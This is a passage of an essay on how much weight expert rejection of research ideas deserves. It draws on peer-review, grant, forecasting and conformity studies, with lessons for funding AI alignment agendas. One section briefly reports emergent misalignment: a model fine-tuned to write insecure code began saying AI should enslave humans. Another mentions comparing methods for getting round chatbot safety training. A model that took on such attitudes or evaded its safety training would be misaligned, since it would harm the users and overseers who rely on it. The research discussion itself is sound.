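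With only six cases, a pattern can also appear by chance. If someone tossed a coin to label each case "yes" or "no" on some feature, the labels would perfectly separate the three mistaken dismissals from the three correct ones once in 32 attempts, on average. With twenty unrelated features labeled this way, the chance that at least one would separate them perfectly is about 47%. Historians don't label cases at random, but they know how each case ended when they choose which features to compare and how to describe awkward cases. The comparison can suggest questions to ask about a verdict on an alignment agenda, but testing whether the answers predict anything would require new cases.

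### What lists of vindicated outsiders leave out

Some people count vindicated scientists without examining the details of each case. One popular list names scientists whom the establishment supposedly ridiculed before they turned out to be right. In his Slate Star Codex post *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries and thought about a third really fitted that description.

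Alexander fully accepted two cases. Other scientists ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about plasmas in space for thirty years, and geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for decades because he said that an enormous flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. Alexander gave half a point each to Ernst Chladni, who argued that meteorites were real, and to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose work on black holes the astronomer Arthur Eddington fiercely attacked. Chladni won most people over within ten years, and Chandrasekhar had quiet support from Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli.

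The other six entries were weaker examples of ridiculed scientists. Svante Arrhenius's examiners were unimpressed by his theory that dissolved salts split into charged particles, but leading chemists competed to work with him. Robert Bakker learned from his professor that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. Alexander found no sign that anyone had ridiculed Christian Doppler or that British scientists had called the television pioneer John Logie Baird a swindler. Even by the list's own account, nobody had ridiculed the inventors of the transistor or the discoverers of the structure of DNA.

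Alexander guesses that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. He worked quickly, partly from short online biographies, and the list's compiler disputed some of his conclusions. Even so, his review shows how easily people turn a slow start or an argument with a boss into a story of persecution. Even ten years may be too long for alignment. If experts wrongly rejected an agenda in 2026 and accepted it in 2036, their acceptance would come three years after the AI safety leaders' median date for AGI.

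A list of famous dismissals doesn't show how often experts are wrong, even if every story on it is true. Suppose experts reject 1,000 ideas and 20 of them later succeed. Someone compiles a list of 15 of the successes and 5 notorious failures. Three quarters of the ideas on the list worked, although only 2% of all the rejected ideas did. Real lists can be skewed in this way because people write books about Wegener, while hardly anyone remembers the hundreds of ideas that failed. The six cases in this section can't provide a base rate either, because they were chosen to include three mistaken dismissals and three correct ones.

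To apply Bayes' rule, we also need to know what share of successful ideas experts rejected, which requires counting the successful ideas they accepted. If experts rejected 20 successful ideas and accepted 180, they rejected 10% of the total. If they accepted only 20, they rejected half. Their rejections would be much stronger evidence in the first case, but a list of the 20 rejected successes would be the same in both.

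Radomski and colleagues think that communities rarely abandon a better theory too early. Their main examples are continental drift, ulcers and Mendel's genetics. They say that scientists usually stay divided when a good theory is in trouble, so someone keeps working on it. This is plausible, and drift had supporters working on it throughout. But historians can only recognise a mistaken dismissal if somebody later revives the idea. If Warren had used a weaker microscope in 1979, the ulcer hypothesis might have stayed on the list of correct dismissals for years. Other good ideas may still be on that list, and nobody can count them.

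A fair count would have to start before anyone knew the outcomes. Someone could take every proposal a funder considered in a given year, record what the reviewers predicted, and check twenty years later which ones had worked. The funder would also have to support some proposals its reviewers disliked, because otherwise most of those would never be tested.

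## How well expert judgments of research predict its results

Studies of peer review come closest to measuring how well expert judgments predict research results, because journals, conferences and funders record reviewers' opinions, which can be checked years later against what became of the research. The most useful figure for alignment researchers would be the share of rejected approaches that would have worked if pursued, but this is hard to observe because rejection often ends the work. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an older estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the proposals that funders turn down.

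Rejected conference papers are also hard to trace. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) tried to trace the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They found 680, and the other 584 had changed beyond recognition or never appeared. If 5% of the papers they found had turned out to be important, the share among all the rejected papers would be anywhere from 2.7%, if none of the missing papers would have been important, to 49%, if all of them would have been. The true figure is presumably near the low end, since authors tend to persist with their best work, but that is a guess because nobody can read the missing papers.

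### What journals turn away

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts sent to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the other 946 were published elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). Papers that reviewers liked better generally earned more citations. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers. Editors turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers, according to *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014).

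The journals accepted so few papers that a lottery might also have missed all 14. Someone who drew 62 of the 819 published papers at random would miss them about one time in three, so the result doesn't show that editors are biased against outstanding work. It does show that they can't reliably recognise it, because editors with a one in four chance of accepting each such paper would have missed all 14 less than 2% of the time. The journals rejected all of the top 14 and 92% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.08, though with such a small sample it could be as low as 0.87. A rejection from these journals was therefore practically no evidence that a paper would fall outside the top 14.

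Bloom, an editor at one of the three journals, the *BMJ*, replies that its research editors don't choose papers for their likely citations, but look for work that could change clinical practice and interest a broad readership. That is a fair objection to measuring success by citations. However, a *BMJ* study presented at the Peer Review Congress compared editors' estimates of how often manuscripts would be cited with how often they were. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the editors scored between 0.02 and 0.27.

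A low acceptance rate also limits how much we can learn from a rejection. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposals would succeed and a funder can afford six. Even with perfect foresight, the funder has to reject 14 of the 20, along with the 80 that would fail. A proposal that would succeed is then still 70% as likely to be rejected as one that would fail, a likelihood ratio of 0.7. When such a funder turns down an agenda, that is a much weaker judgment against it than when reviewers call it unworkable.

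Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, had more data and reached a conclusion more favorable to expert judgment. They asked ecologists which journals, if any, had rejected their papers before publication, and the answers covered 10,580 papers. A paper counted as high-impact if it had more citations than 90% of the papers published that year by the journal judging it. High-impact papers were only 23% as likely as ordinary ones to have been rejected by an editor without review, and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review. These figures are likelihood ratios, 0.23 and 0.41, and few other studies measure anything so close to what Bayes' rule requires.

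The ratios may make journals look better than they are, because a rejection can itself lower a paper's citations. A rejected paper comes out later, usually in a less prominent journal, and researchers tend to cite prominent journals more. But Paine and Fox could only survey authors whose papers eventually appeared. If the papers that never appeared were mostly poor, the survey missed many correct rejections, and the true ratios are lower. Authors also seem to have forgotten or left out some rejections. For the five journals with independent figures, the rejection rate in the survey was only 58% to 71% of the true rate.

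Paine and Fox also estimated how often journals reject papers by mistake, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. Among papers that moved to a less prominent journal, only 3.8% earned more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. But 9.2% of rejected papers reached the top tenth of the journal that finally published them, compared with, by definition, about 10% of all papers there.

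### When two committees judge the same paper

Another way to test expert judgment is to have two groups judge the same work. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who were running NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, compared with an expected 35% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 15% of the time.

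We can calculate a likelihood ratio from these figures if we assume that 23% of the papers deserved a place (about the share each committee accepted) and that the committees made their mistakes independently. To match both the acceptance rate and the amount of disagreement, each committee must then have accepted about 68% of the deserving papers and 9% of the others. A rejection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.32/0.91, or about 0.35.

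The assumption of independent mistakes is generous to the committees. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting the references in each paper and still choose badly. If both committees undervalue the same kind of paper, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are, and the true ratio is closer to 1.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' quality scores with citations. Among the accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the logarithm of citations, so "good" is a strong word. The accepted papers had also already passed review, so their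 scores covered a narrower range, which alone would weaken the correlation. One rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

Committees agree least about which work is best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Two panels ranking alignment agendas may also disagree most about which are best.

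Researchers aren't reliable judges of their own work either. In a survey at the 2021 conference, the typical author gave their paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% of papers were accepted. Co-authors who had written several papers disagreed over which was better about a third of the time. An agenda's supporters may be just as overconfident, so evidence that critics are unreliable isn't a reason to trust the supporters' estimates.

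### Grant reviewers and breakthroughs

Grant reviewers judge research before anyone has done it, which makes their job harder than journal reviewers' and makes them a better comparison for people judging an alignment agenda. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008, in a paper that Science in the Classroom republished with notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?*. NIH review panels give each application a percentile score, and lower is better. A score about 10 points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions. The panels were therefore picking up information about the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

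Review panels were particularly good at spotting the strongest proposals. Grants with the best scores, near 0, each produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% by citations than grants with scores near 10. Such papers are so rare that an extra 0.05 doubles the average. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. So a panel's enthusiasm for a proposal is useful evidence about its chance of a breakthrough, but the difference between a lukewarm score and a slightly worse one is hardly any evidence.

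These panels showed the opposite pattern from the NeurIPS reviewers. Their scores distinguished well among strong proposals but didn't help screen out work that few people would cite. Experts are therefore not always better at rejecting bad ideas than at recognising good ones. The two studies measured different outcomes across different ranges of quality, so we can't tell which pattern a panel judging alignment agendas would follow.

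Li and Agha studied only funded grants, because funding itself makes researchers more productive and would distort a comparison with unfunded ones. They think it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejects high-potential applications, since funded grants with better scores tended to have better results. But that assumes the same pattern holds among unfunded applications. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and NIH staff had chosen them despite their scores. Among these, grants with worse scores tended to get more citations. This suggests that a second judge can find good proposals among those that reviewers would reject, but not that such proposals are generally good, since the staff presumably picked unusually promising cases.

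### Do experts mark down new ideas?

Many alignment agendas are unusual, so it matters whether reviewers treat unusual ideas fairly. Boudreau and colleagues tested this during a real grant competition at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150 short ones, without knowing who wrote them. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its pairs of standard medical keywords that had never appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals received lower scores, although a little novelty raised scores.

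They think reviewers misjudge ideas that fall outside the accepted way of doing things, but they acknowledge that highly novel proposals may really be worse on average. They never observed how the research turned out, and it isn't possible to make a proposal more novel without changing anything else about it. The low scores are therefore consistent with both bias and good judgment.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about 1.1 points out of 10 lower than the most distant ones. The paper suggests that specialists notice more of a proposal's problems. Specialists may favour agendas they have joined, but they may also be the harshest judges of other people's proposals in their area. Anyone comparing a specialist's low score with a generalist's score for another agenda needs to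 correct somewhat for this harshness.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, observed how research turned out, but only for published papers. They examined 773,311 articles from 2001 and called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. About 89% of the papers made no new combinations. Highly novel papers were riskier, in that their citation counts varied more, but they were also more likely to be among the 1% most cited. Most of the extra citations came from other fields, and in their own field these papers were no more likely than ordinary ones to be highly cited.

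LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), a summary of the same research, also reports that moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain a significantly higher chance of being among the most cited. Anyone who checks expert verdicts after two or three years will therefore give the experts too much credit for dismissing new ideas. The most novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of average citations, was 18% lower than for comparable papers.

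However, the measure of novelty makes new ideas look somewhat better than they are. To exclude trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues counted a new combination only if another paper reused it within three years. This leaves out the new combinations that nobody reused in that time, and a researcher who has just had an unusual idea can't know whether anyone will follow it up.

### Guessing which AI idea will win

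Citations measure attention as well as quality, so an approach can be widely cited without working. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a more direct measure, performance on a set of standard tests. They described 45 pairs of AI methods, each pair with a shared goal, such as getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which method had performed better. They recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, and took the majority opinion of the five assigned to each pair.

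The experts' majority choice was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what chance would produce. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers, and it scored 64.4%. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the model, because its answer counted as correct only if it chose the same winner when the order of the two methods was swapped. Counting only the best expert on each topic would have raised the human score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts by their performance on the same questions.

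The experts hardly agreed with each other, either. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, but each expert is counted in that majority, which raises the figure. Five people tossing coins would each match the majority about 69% of the time.

With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also much harder than most decisions about research. Both methods in a pair came from the same published paper, so somebody had already thought each of them worth testing, and most hopeless ideas would have been dropped earlier. Experts may be wrong about half of such pairs and still be very good at telling plausible ideas from hopeless ones. Wen and colleagues had also chosen a difficult set, on which their model did worse than its 77% on the full test.

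The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, working from summaries. An experienced researcher with a week to read the papers might do better. The experts also judged only which method won, and the two methods in a pair could both be excellent or both be worthless for the problem they were meant to solve.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. They trained a small language model on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 others. It chose the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, without special training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the winner in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The trained model did better when the margin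 between the methods was wider, getting about 71% of the closest contests right and about 85% of the rest.

Mule and colleagues' result shows that a method's description contains clues about how well it will perform. They didn't test human experts, so the result can't show whether people would do better on a broader set of pairs. The trained models probably did so well partly because they had seen thousands of examples with the right answer attached. Researchers rarely get feedback like that, and people who judge alignment agendas get almost none.

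The trained model was much less accurate outside language processing. On newer contests in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. Those contests included near-ties, which would have made them harder. The main test was also easier than real forecasting, because the methods in its training and test sets came from the same years. But if a model's accuracy can fall this much between neighbouring fields, we should be careful about assuming that a good judge of AI methods is also a good judge of agent foundations.

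### Carrying out the ideas

All these pairs leave out ideas that nobody tried. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and two co-authors recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned to them at random, so unpopular ideas were tested too. Some ideas came from human experts and others from a language model. Reviewers rated the model's ideas more highly before they were carried out. Afterwards, ratings of the model's ideas fell further than ratings of the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared.

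This is better evidence against trusting experts' enthusiasm than against trusting their rejections. The reviewers liked ideas that turned out to have problems nobody could see in the proposals. A fluent description can make a flawed idea appealing whether a person or a language model writes it, and supporters of an agenda usually describe it fluently.

Wen and colleagues tested their prediction system on 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas like these and standard methods. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6%), but coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Even a small test like this takes a lot of work, which helps to explain why so few people have run one.

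Experts do better when they predict whether someone else's published result will hold up. In several psychology and economics projects, researchers bet on whether other teams would get the same result when they repeated an experiment. The betting favored the right outcome about seven times in ten, and roughly half the results held up. If the bettors were equally good at predicting successes and failures, their predictions of failure had a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

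These bettors could see the original data and sample size, and they knew exactly which experiment the other team would run and what would count as success. That made their question easier than judging a whole alignment agenda, where experts have none of this information. Some judgments about alignment are similar to the bettors', such as whether a published interpretability result will also hold for a larger model.

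### Predictions about alignment

Very few predictions by alignment researchers have been scored. The best-known test concerns emergent misalignment, reported in early 2025. Researchers trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began behaving badly on unrelated subjects, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. Before releasing the result, they showed other researchers a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real findings as highly surprising.

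The survey is a useful warning about how well anyone understands these models, but it is weak evidence of how well experts predict results. Respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate how accurate they were. Researchers are also more likely to survey their colleagues about a result they already think is strange. A fair test would include the many experiments that turned out as everyone expected.

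Most other opinions about alignment agendas can't be scored. The forum statement about deceptive AIs and interpretability tools has no deadline, so it can never turn out false. O'Brien and colleagues' question about tractability has a two-year limit, but the answers can't be checked unless someone provides the hypothetical extra $10 million.

Vague predictions are hard to score fairly, even when they have a deadline. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict research ideas and then checked whether later papers had taken them up. One family of models scored better than GPT-4.1 but also made broader predictions, and Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much the breadth had helped. Similarly, an alignment expert who predicts that "interpretability will run into serious problems" is more likely to be counted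 as right than one who names a method, a model and a date.

Collecting better predictions would take little effort, since a research team could ask a few colleagues for probabilities before running each experiment. But by the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 resolved yes-or-no questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. A group of laboratories could collect that many in a year or two if they pooled their questions.

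### From papers to agendas

The table shows what the available numbers would mean for a researcher who gives an agenda a 20% chance of working and then learns that experts have rejected it.

| Who gave the verdict | What counted as success | Likelihood ratio of a rejection | Chance after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology editors, without review | Citations in the journal's top tenth | 0.23 | 5% |
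| NeurIPS committees, if they err independently | Deserving a place at the conference | 0.35 | 8% |
| Ecology journals, after review | Citations in the journal's top tenth | 0.41 | 9% |
| Researchers betting on repeated experiments | The original result holding up | 0.43 | 10% |
| Experts comparing two AI methods | Better test scores | 1.04 | 21% |
| Three medical journals | Being one of the 14 most-cited papers | 1.08 | 21% |

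The two ratios slightly above 1 come from small samples, so they aren't good evidence that rejected approaches are more likely to work. For the experts comparing AI methods, the plausible range is about 0.6 to 1.9.

The ratio of 0.41 is probably the best starting point for a panel that has studied an agenda carefully, since it comes from a large sample and from reviewers who had read the work. Multiplying it by itself for every expert on the panel would be a mistake, because it already describes a journal's decision after hearing from its reviewers. For experts who have thought about the agenda for only a few minutes, a ratio closer to 1 is more reasonable.

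No one has tested whether any of these ratios applies to an agenda. Reviewers of a finished paper can check its methods and results, while critics of an agenda have to predict work that many people might do over ten years, which should push the ratio towards 1. But if an expert knows a good reason why one step in the agenda's theory of impact can't succeed, the ratio could be far below 0.23, and the researcher should examine that reason instead of relying on averages from journals.

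Success is also much rarer and harder to define for an agenda than for a paper. One paper in ten reaches the top tenth by definition, but perhaps no current agenda will make advanced AI safe. The medical journals' results suggest that experts who can sort ordinary work fairly well may have no special ability to recognise rare exceptions. If a successful alignment agenda would be such an exception, the ratio near 1 is the relevant one, even though it is based on only 14 papers.

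Experts' doubts can also be self-fulfilling. If they keep people and money away from an agenda, it will probably fail even if the idea was sound, and the experts will appear to have been right. This problem is weaker for journals, because a rejected author can submit the finished paper elsewhere. Researchers whose agenda needs 50 people can't get funding elsewhere if the experts who rejected it also advise the other funders.

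## How social pressure and funding shape a consensus

Twenty experts can all say that an agenda won't work when only two of them have judged it for themselves. Economists call this an information cascade. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) credits Abhijit Banerjee with first showing, in 1992, that a cascade can happen even when everyone reasons sensibly.

Suppose a group of researchers initially give an agenda a 50% chance of being sound. Each reads about it alone and forms an impression, which is right 70% of the time. They then announce their verdicts in turn, hearing the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own impression. The agenda is sound, but the first two researchers both form the impression that it isn't.

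1. The first researcher has a bad impression and says the agenda won't work.
2. The second also has a bad impression and says the same.
3. The third has a good impression. She infers that the first two had bad ones, which makes it two against one and leaves the agenda with a 30% chance. She says it won't work.
4. The fourth has a good impression too. He knows the third would have said no whatever she had thought, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He also counts two against one, and says no.
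5. Everyone after him reasons the same way.

A sound agenda is expected to give 14 of 20 researchers a good impression. If it does, the 20 impressions together favour the agenda by about 880 to 1, yet all 20 researchers still say it won't work.

In this example, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If 21 researchers voted secretly instead, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. An outsider who initially gives the approach a 20% chance of working, and knows that the verdict came from a cascade, should count the verdict as two opinions and lower that chance to about 4%. Someone who mistook it for twenty independent opinions would lower it to about one in 90 million.

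Cascades break easily because they rest on so little evidence. If the third researcher had published her notes, the fourth would have counted two good impressions against two bad ones and said what he thought. Alignment researchers publish a lot of arguments, so pure cascades are probably uncommon among people who read those arguments. Someone who just hears at a conference that "nobody serious believes in formal verification" learns the verdict but not the reasons for it.

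### Going along in public

People in a cascade believe what they say, but people can also go along with colleagues while privately disagreeing. In the early 1700s the physician Charles Maitland oversaw the inoculation of Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's son against smallpox in Turkey. He knew the method worked, but back in England he was reluctant to use it in front of other doctors.

Weatherall and O'Connor added this kind of pressure to Zollman's simulations of researchers choosing between two methods. Their researchers value a method by

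believed success rate + c × (neighbours using it − neighbours not using it)

where c is how much they care about matching one neighbour. Take a researcher who thinks a new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%, and whose five neighbours all use the old one. With c = 0.02, the new method is worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 to her, and the old one 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. She uses the old method, and her neighbours never see the results that might have changed their minds.

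In simulations where groups of ten chose between methods with success rates of 55% and 50%, 96% of the groups settled on the better method when c was close to zero, but only 55% did at c = 0.1. A c of 0.1 is heavy pressure, since matching a single neighbour is then worth twice the real difference between the methods, and nobody has measured c for actual scientists. The results with more options are more worrying for alignment, which has dozens of agendas. With five methods and strong conformity, groups found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random, compared with more than 88% without conformity.

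High stakes can make people conform less or more, depending on how hard the task is. Weatherall and O'Connor cite an experiment in which people were less likely to copy others' wrong answers on easy tasks when they thought the task was important and were paid for being right. On hard tasks, the same conditions made them more likely to copy, presumably because people who were unsure looked to others for help. Judging an alignment agenda is important and hard, so high stakes may make researchers conform more.

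Copying can also be useful. In another of Zollman's models, people who adopt the majority opinion of their neighbours often end up closer to the truth, because the majority combines many separate pieces of information. This requires people's first impressions to be independent and better than chance. Copying helps most where people can't share their data, and agent foundations has little data to share. But nobody knows whether first impressions of agent foundations are better than chance.

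Private disagreement is easier to find than a cascade because an anonymous poll should reveal it. In a cascade, people would give the same answer anonymously as they do publicly, so the poll would also need to ask for the private estimates that Lewis recommends keeping.

### Who joins and who leaves

Opinion within a field also depends on who works in it. Suppose 100 newcomers give an agenda a 20% chance of success on average, and the ten most hopeful, who average 40%, join it. The agenda's specialists are then twice as optimistic as the newcomers were on average, although nobody has learned anything. The other 90 average about 18%, so self-selection distorts the specialists' opinion far more than the outsiders'.

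Some of the ten then give up. They know more about the agenda's problems than any other critic, but a survey of specialists will miss them once they have changed topics, and a survey of outsiders will group them with people who never studied the agenda. An interpretability or verification researcher who wants a well-informed negative verdict should find people who left and ask why, since some will have stopped believing in the idea and others will have lost their funding.

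Established scientists can also affect who joins a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive, excluding these scientists' own papers. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though that estimate is imprecise.

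Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and few of them were the star's old rivals. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. The newcomers applied more recent ideas from outside the subfield to its main questions, and mostly didn't overturn what the star had believed.

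Few of the stars had the power to keep rivals out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a National Institutes of Health funding panel and three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, since outsiders' contributions rose more after the death of a more eminent star. Outsiders also seemed less willing to enter when the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, though both comparisons are only correlations.

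Other explanations also fit. Outsiders may have stayed away because they expected the star to solve the interesting problems first, in which case staying away would have been a sensible use of their time. Some subfields were ready for new ideas anyway, and the biggest increases came where the star's own programme had been losing momentum. Advance warning of the death doesn't explain the result, which also held for sudden deaths.

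It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so they published less on other subjects. The 8.6% increase is modest, and if leading figures in alignment discourage outsiders to the same degree, the effect is too small to explain why one agenda has ten people and another has five hundred. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, which agent foundations resembles.

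### How money can shift a field without corrupting anyone

In the 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the shorter studies. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views hadn't changed, published prolifically and chaired the conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs.

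By the mid-1980s, researchers without industry money were using the quick measure too. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs killed patients. The drugs may have caused tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths.

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, turned this story into a model. Twenty researchers compare no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher's way of measuring success makes the drug look a bit better or worse than it is. The model then repeats these steps:

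1. Researchers test whichever option they think is better and share the results.
2. A company gives money to anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough, and they use it to run more tests.
3. Occasionally someone leaves, and a newcomer takes their place.
4. The newcomer learns a method from one of the others, and is more likely to learn it from someone who runs many tests.

Funding can shift a consensus without anyone changing their mind because of money. If twenty researchers each run 75 tests per round and a company pays one of them to run 100 more, the chance that a newcomer learns that researcher's method rises from 5% to about 11%. Over many rounds, the company's preferred method spreads. In the simulations, even small amounts of funding made the group noticeably less likely to choose the better option.

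In the model, public money made this worse when it went to the most productive researchers, because the company's money had made some of them productive. It helped only if the public funder didn't count company-paid tests toward a researcher's productivity. Funding had no effect if everyone measured success the same way.

An alignment funder that wants visible progress within a year could have a similar effect. It would favour agendas that produce measurable results on current models, and researchers working on them would train more newcomers. After a decade, most experts might think that research without such results doesn't count. This could happen without anyone being bribed or finding a flaw in agent foundations. How far it has already happened is unknown. In the same model, a funder that prefers accurate methods will spread those, so the harm depends on what the funder selects for.

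### Two reports and what the cuts cost

Funders can also act on a negative verdict all at once, as they did after two government reports on computing. In 1966 the US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported on machine translation. American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research. ALPAC found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no immediate or predictable prospect of a useful system. It also found that the government had no shortage of human translators.

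ALPAC, the committee that reviewed machine translation for the US government in 1966, was right about the methods of the time. Programs relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, and they couldn't tell which meaning of an ambiguous word a writer intended. Much of the committee's case also concerned value for money, and it recommended continued support for computational linguistics and for tools to help human translators. Agencies mostly acted on its criticisms. American funding for machine translation nearly disappeared for more than a decade, although groups in Canada and Europe carried on, and the US Air Force began using a rule-based system called Systran in 1970.

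Around 1990, researchers at IBM showed that a computer could learn to translate using statistics from millions of sentences of Canadian parliamentary debates, which are published in English and French. In 1966 nobody had that much bilingual text in digital form, or computers that could process it, so more money probably wouldn't have produced good translation in the 1970s. But it might have paid for people to start collecting the text and to find out earlier how much a program could learn from it. ALPAC had no evidence about methods that learn from examples, because nobody had properly tried them.

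In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI by James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who didn't work on AI. He thought the field had achieved far less than it had promised. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, so methods that succeed on toy problems can fail on real ones. He thought more highly of industrial automation and computer models of the brain than of the attempt to connect the two by building robots.

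Lighthill was right that search alone wouldn't scale, but AI researchers already knew this and were looking for ways around it. He treated a limit of existing programs as a reason to doubt the field. Britain then cut its funding for AI and didn't restore it on a large scale until 1983, leaving only a few universities doing serious AI research in the meantime. Nobody knows how many researchers changed subject because of the cuts, but others took their work abroad. Geoffrey Hinton, who was a doctoral student in Edinburgh when the report came out, later had trouble finding money in Britain for his research on neural networks and moved to the United States, where he helped to popularise backpropagation.

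The cuts had other causes too. In the United States, Congress had told the Defense Department in 1969 to concentrate on research with direct military uses, and AI would probably have lost funding even without the Lighthill report. But both episodes show how a verdict against existing methods can stop people from testing the next ones. Other countries limited the damage by continuing to fund the research, a protection that an alignment agenda lacks if its funders all take the same advice.

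### Who pays for alignment research

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders and their spending on AI safety, as far as public information allows. Manifund is itself a small funder. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from the 1 November 2026 update.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
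| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | at least 17 | 53 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the listed funding in 2025 and 54% in 2026. By one measure, the listed funding is as concentrated as if it came from about 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. This measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share.

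The forecasts suggest that funding is becoming less concentrated, but they may be wrong. By November the OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of the grants it said it was finalising in June. Coefficient's billion covers catastrophic risks in general, and much of the money in the table pays for policy work, training or security, so alignment research gets only part of it. Some funders also give to each other, so the table counts some dollars twice.

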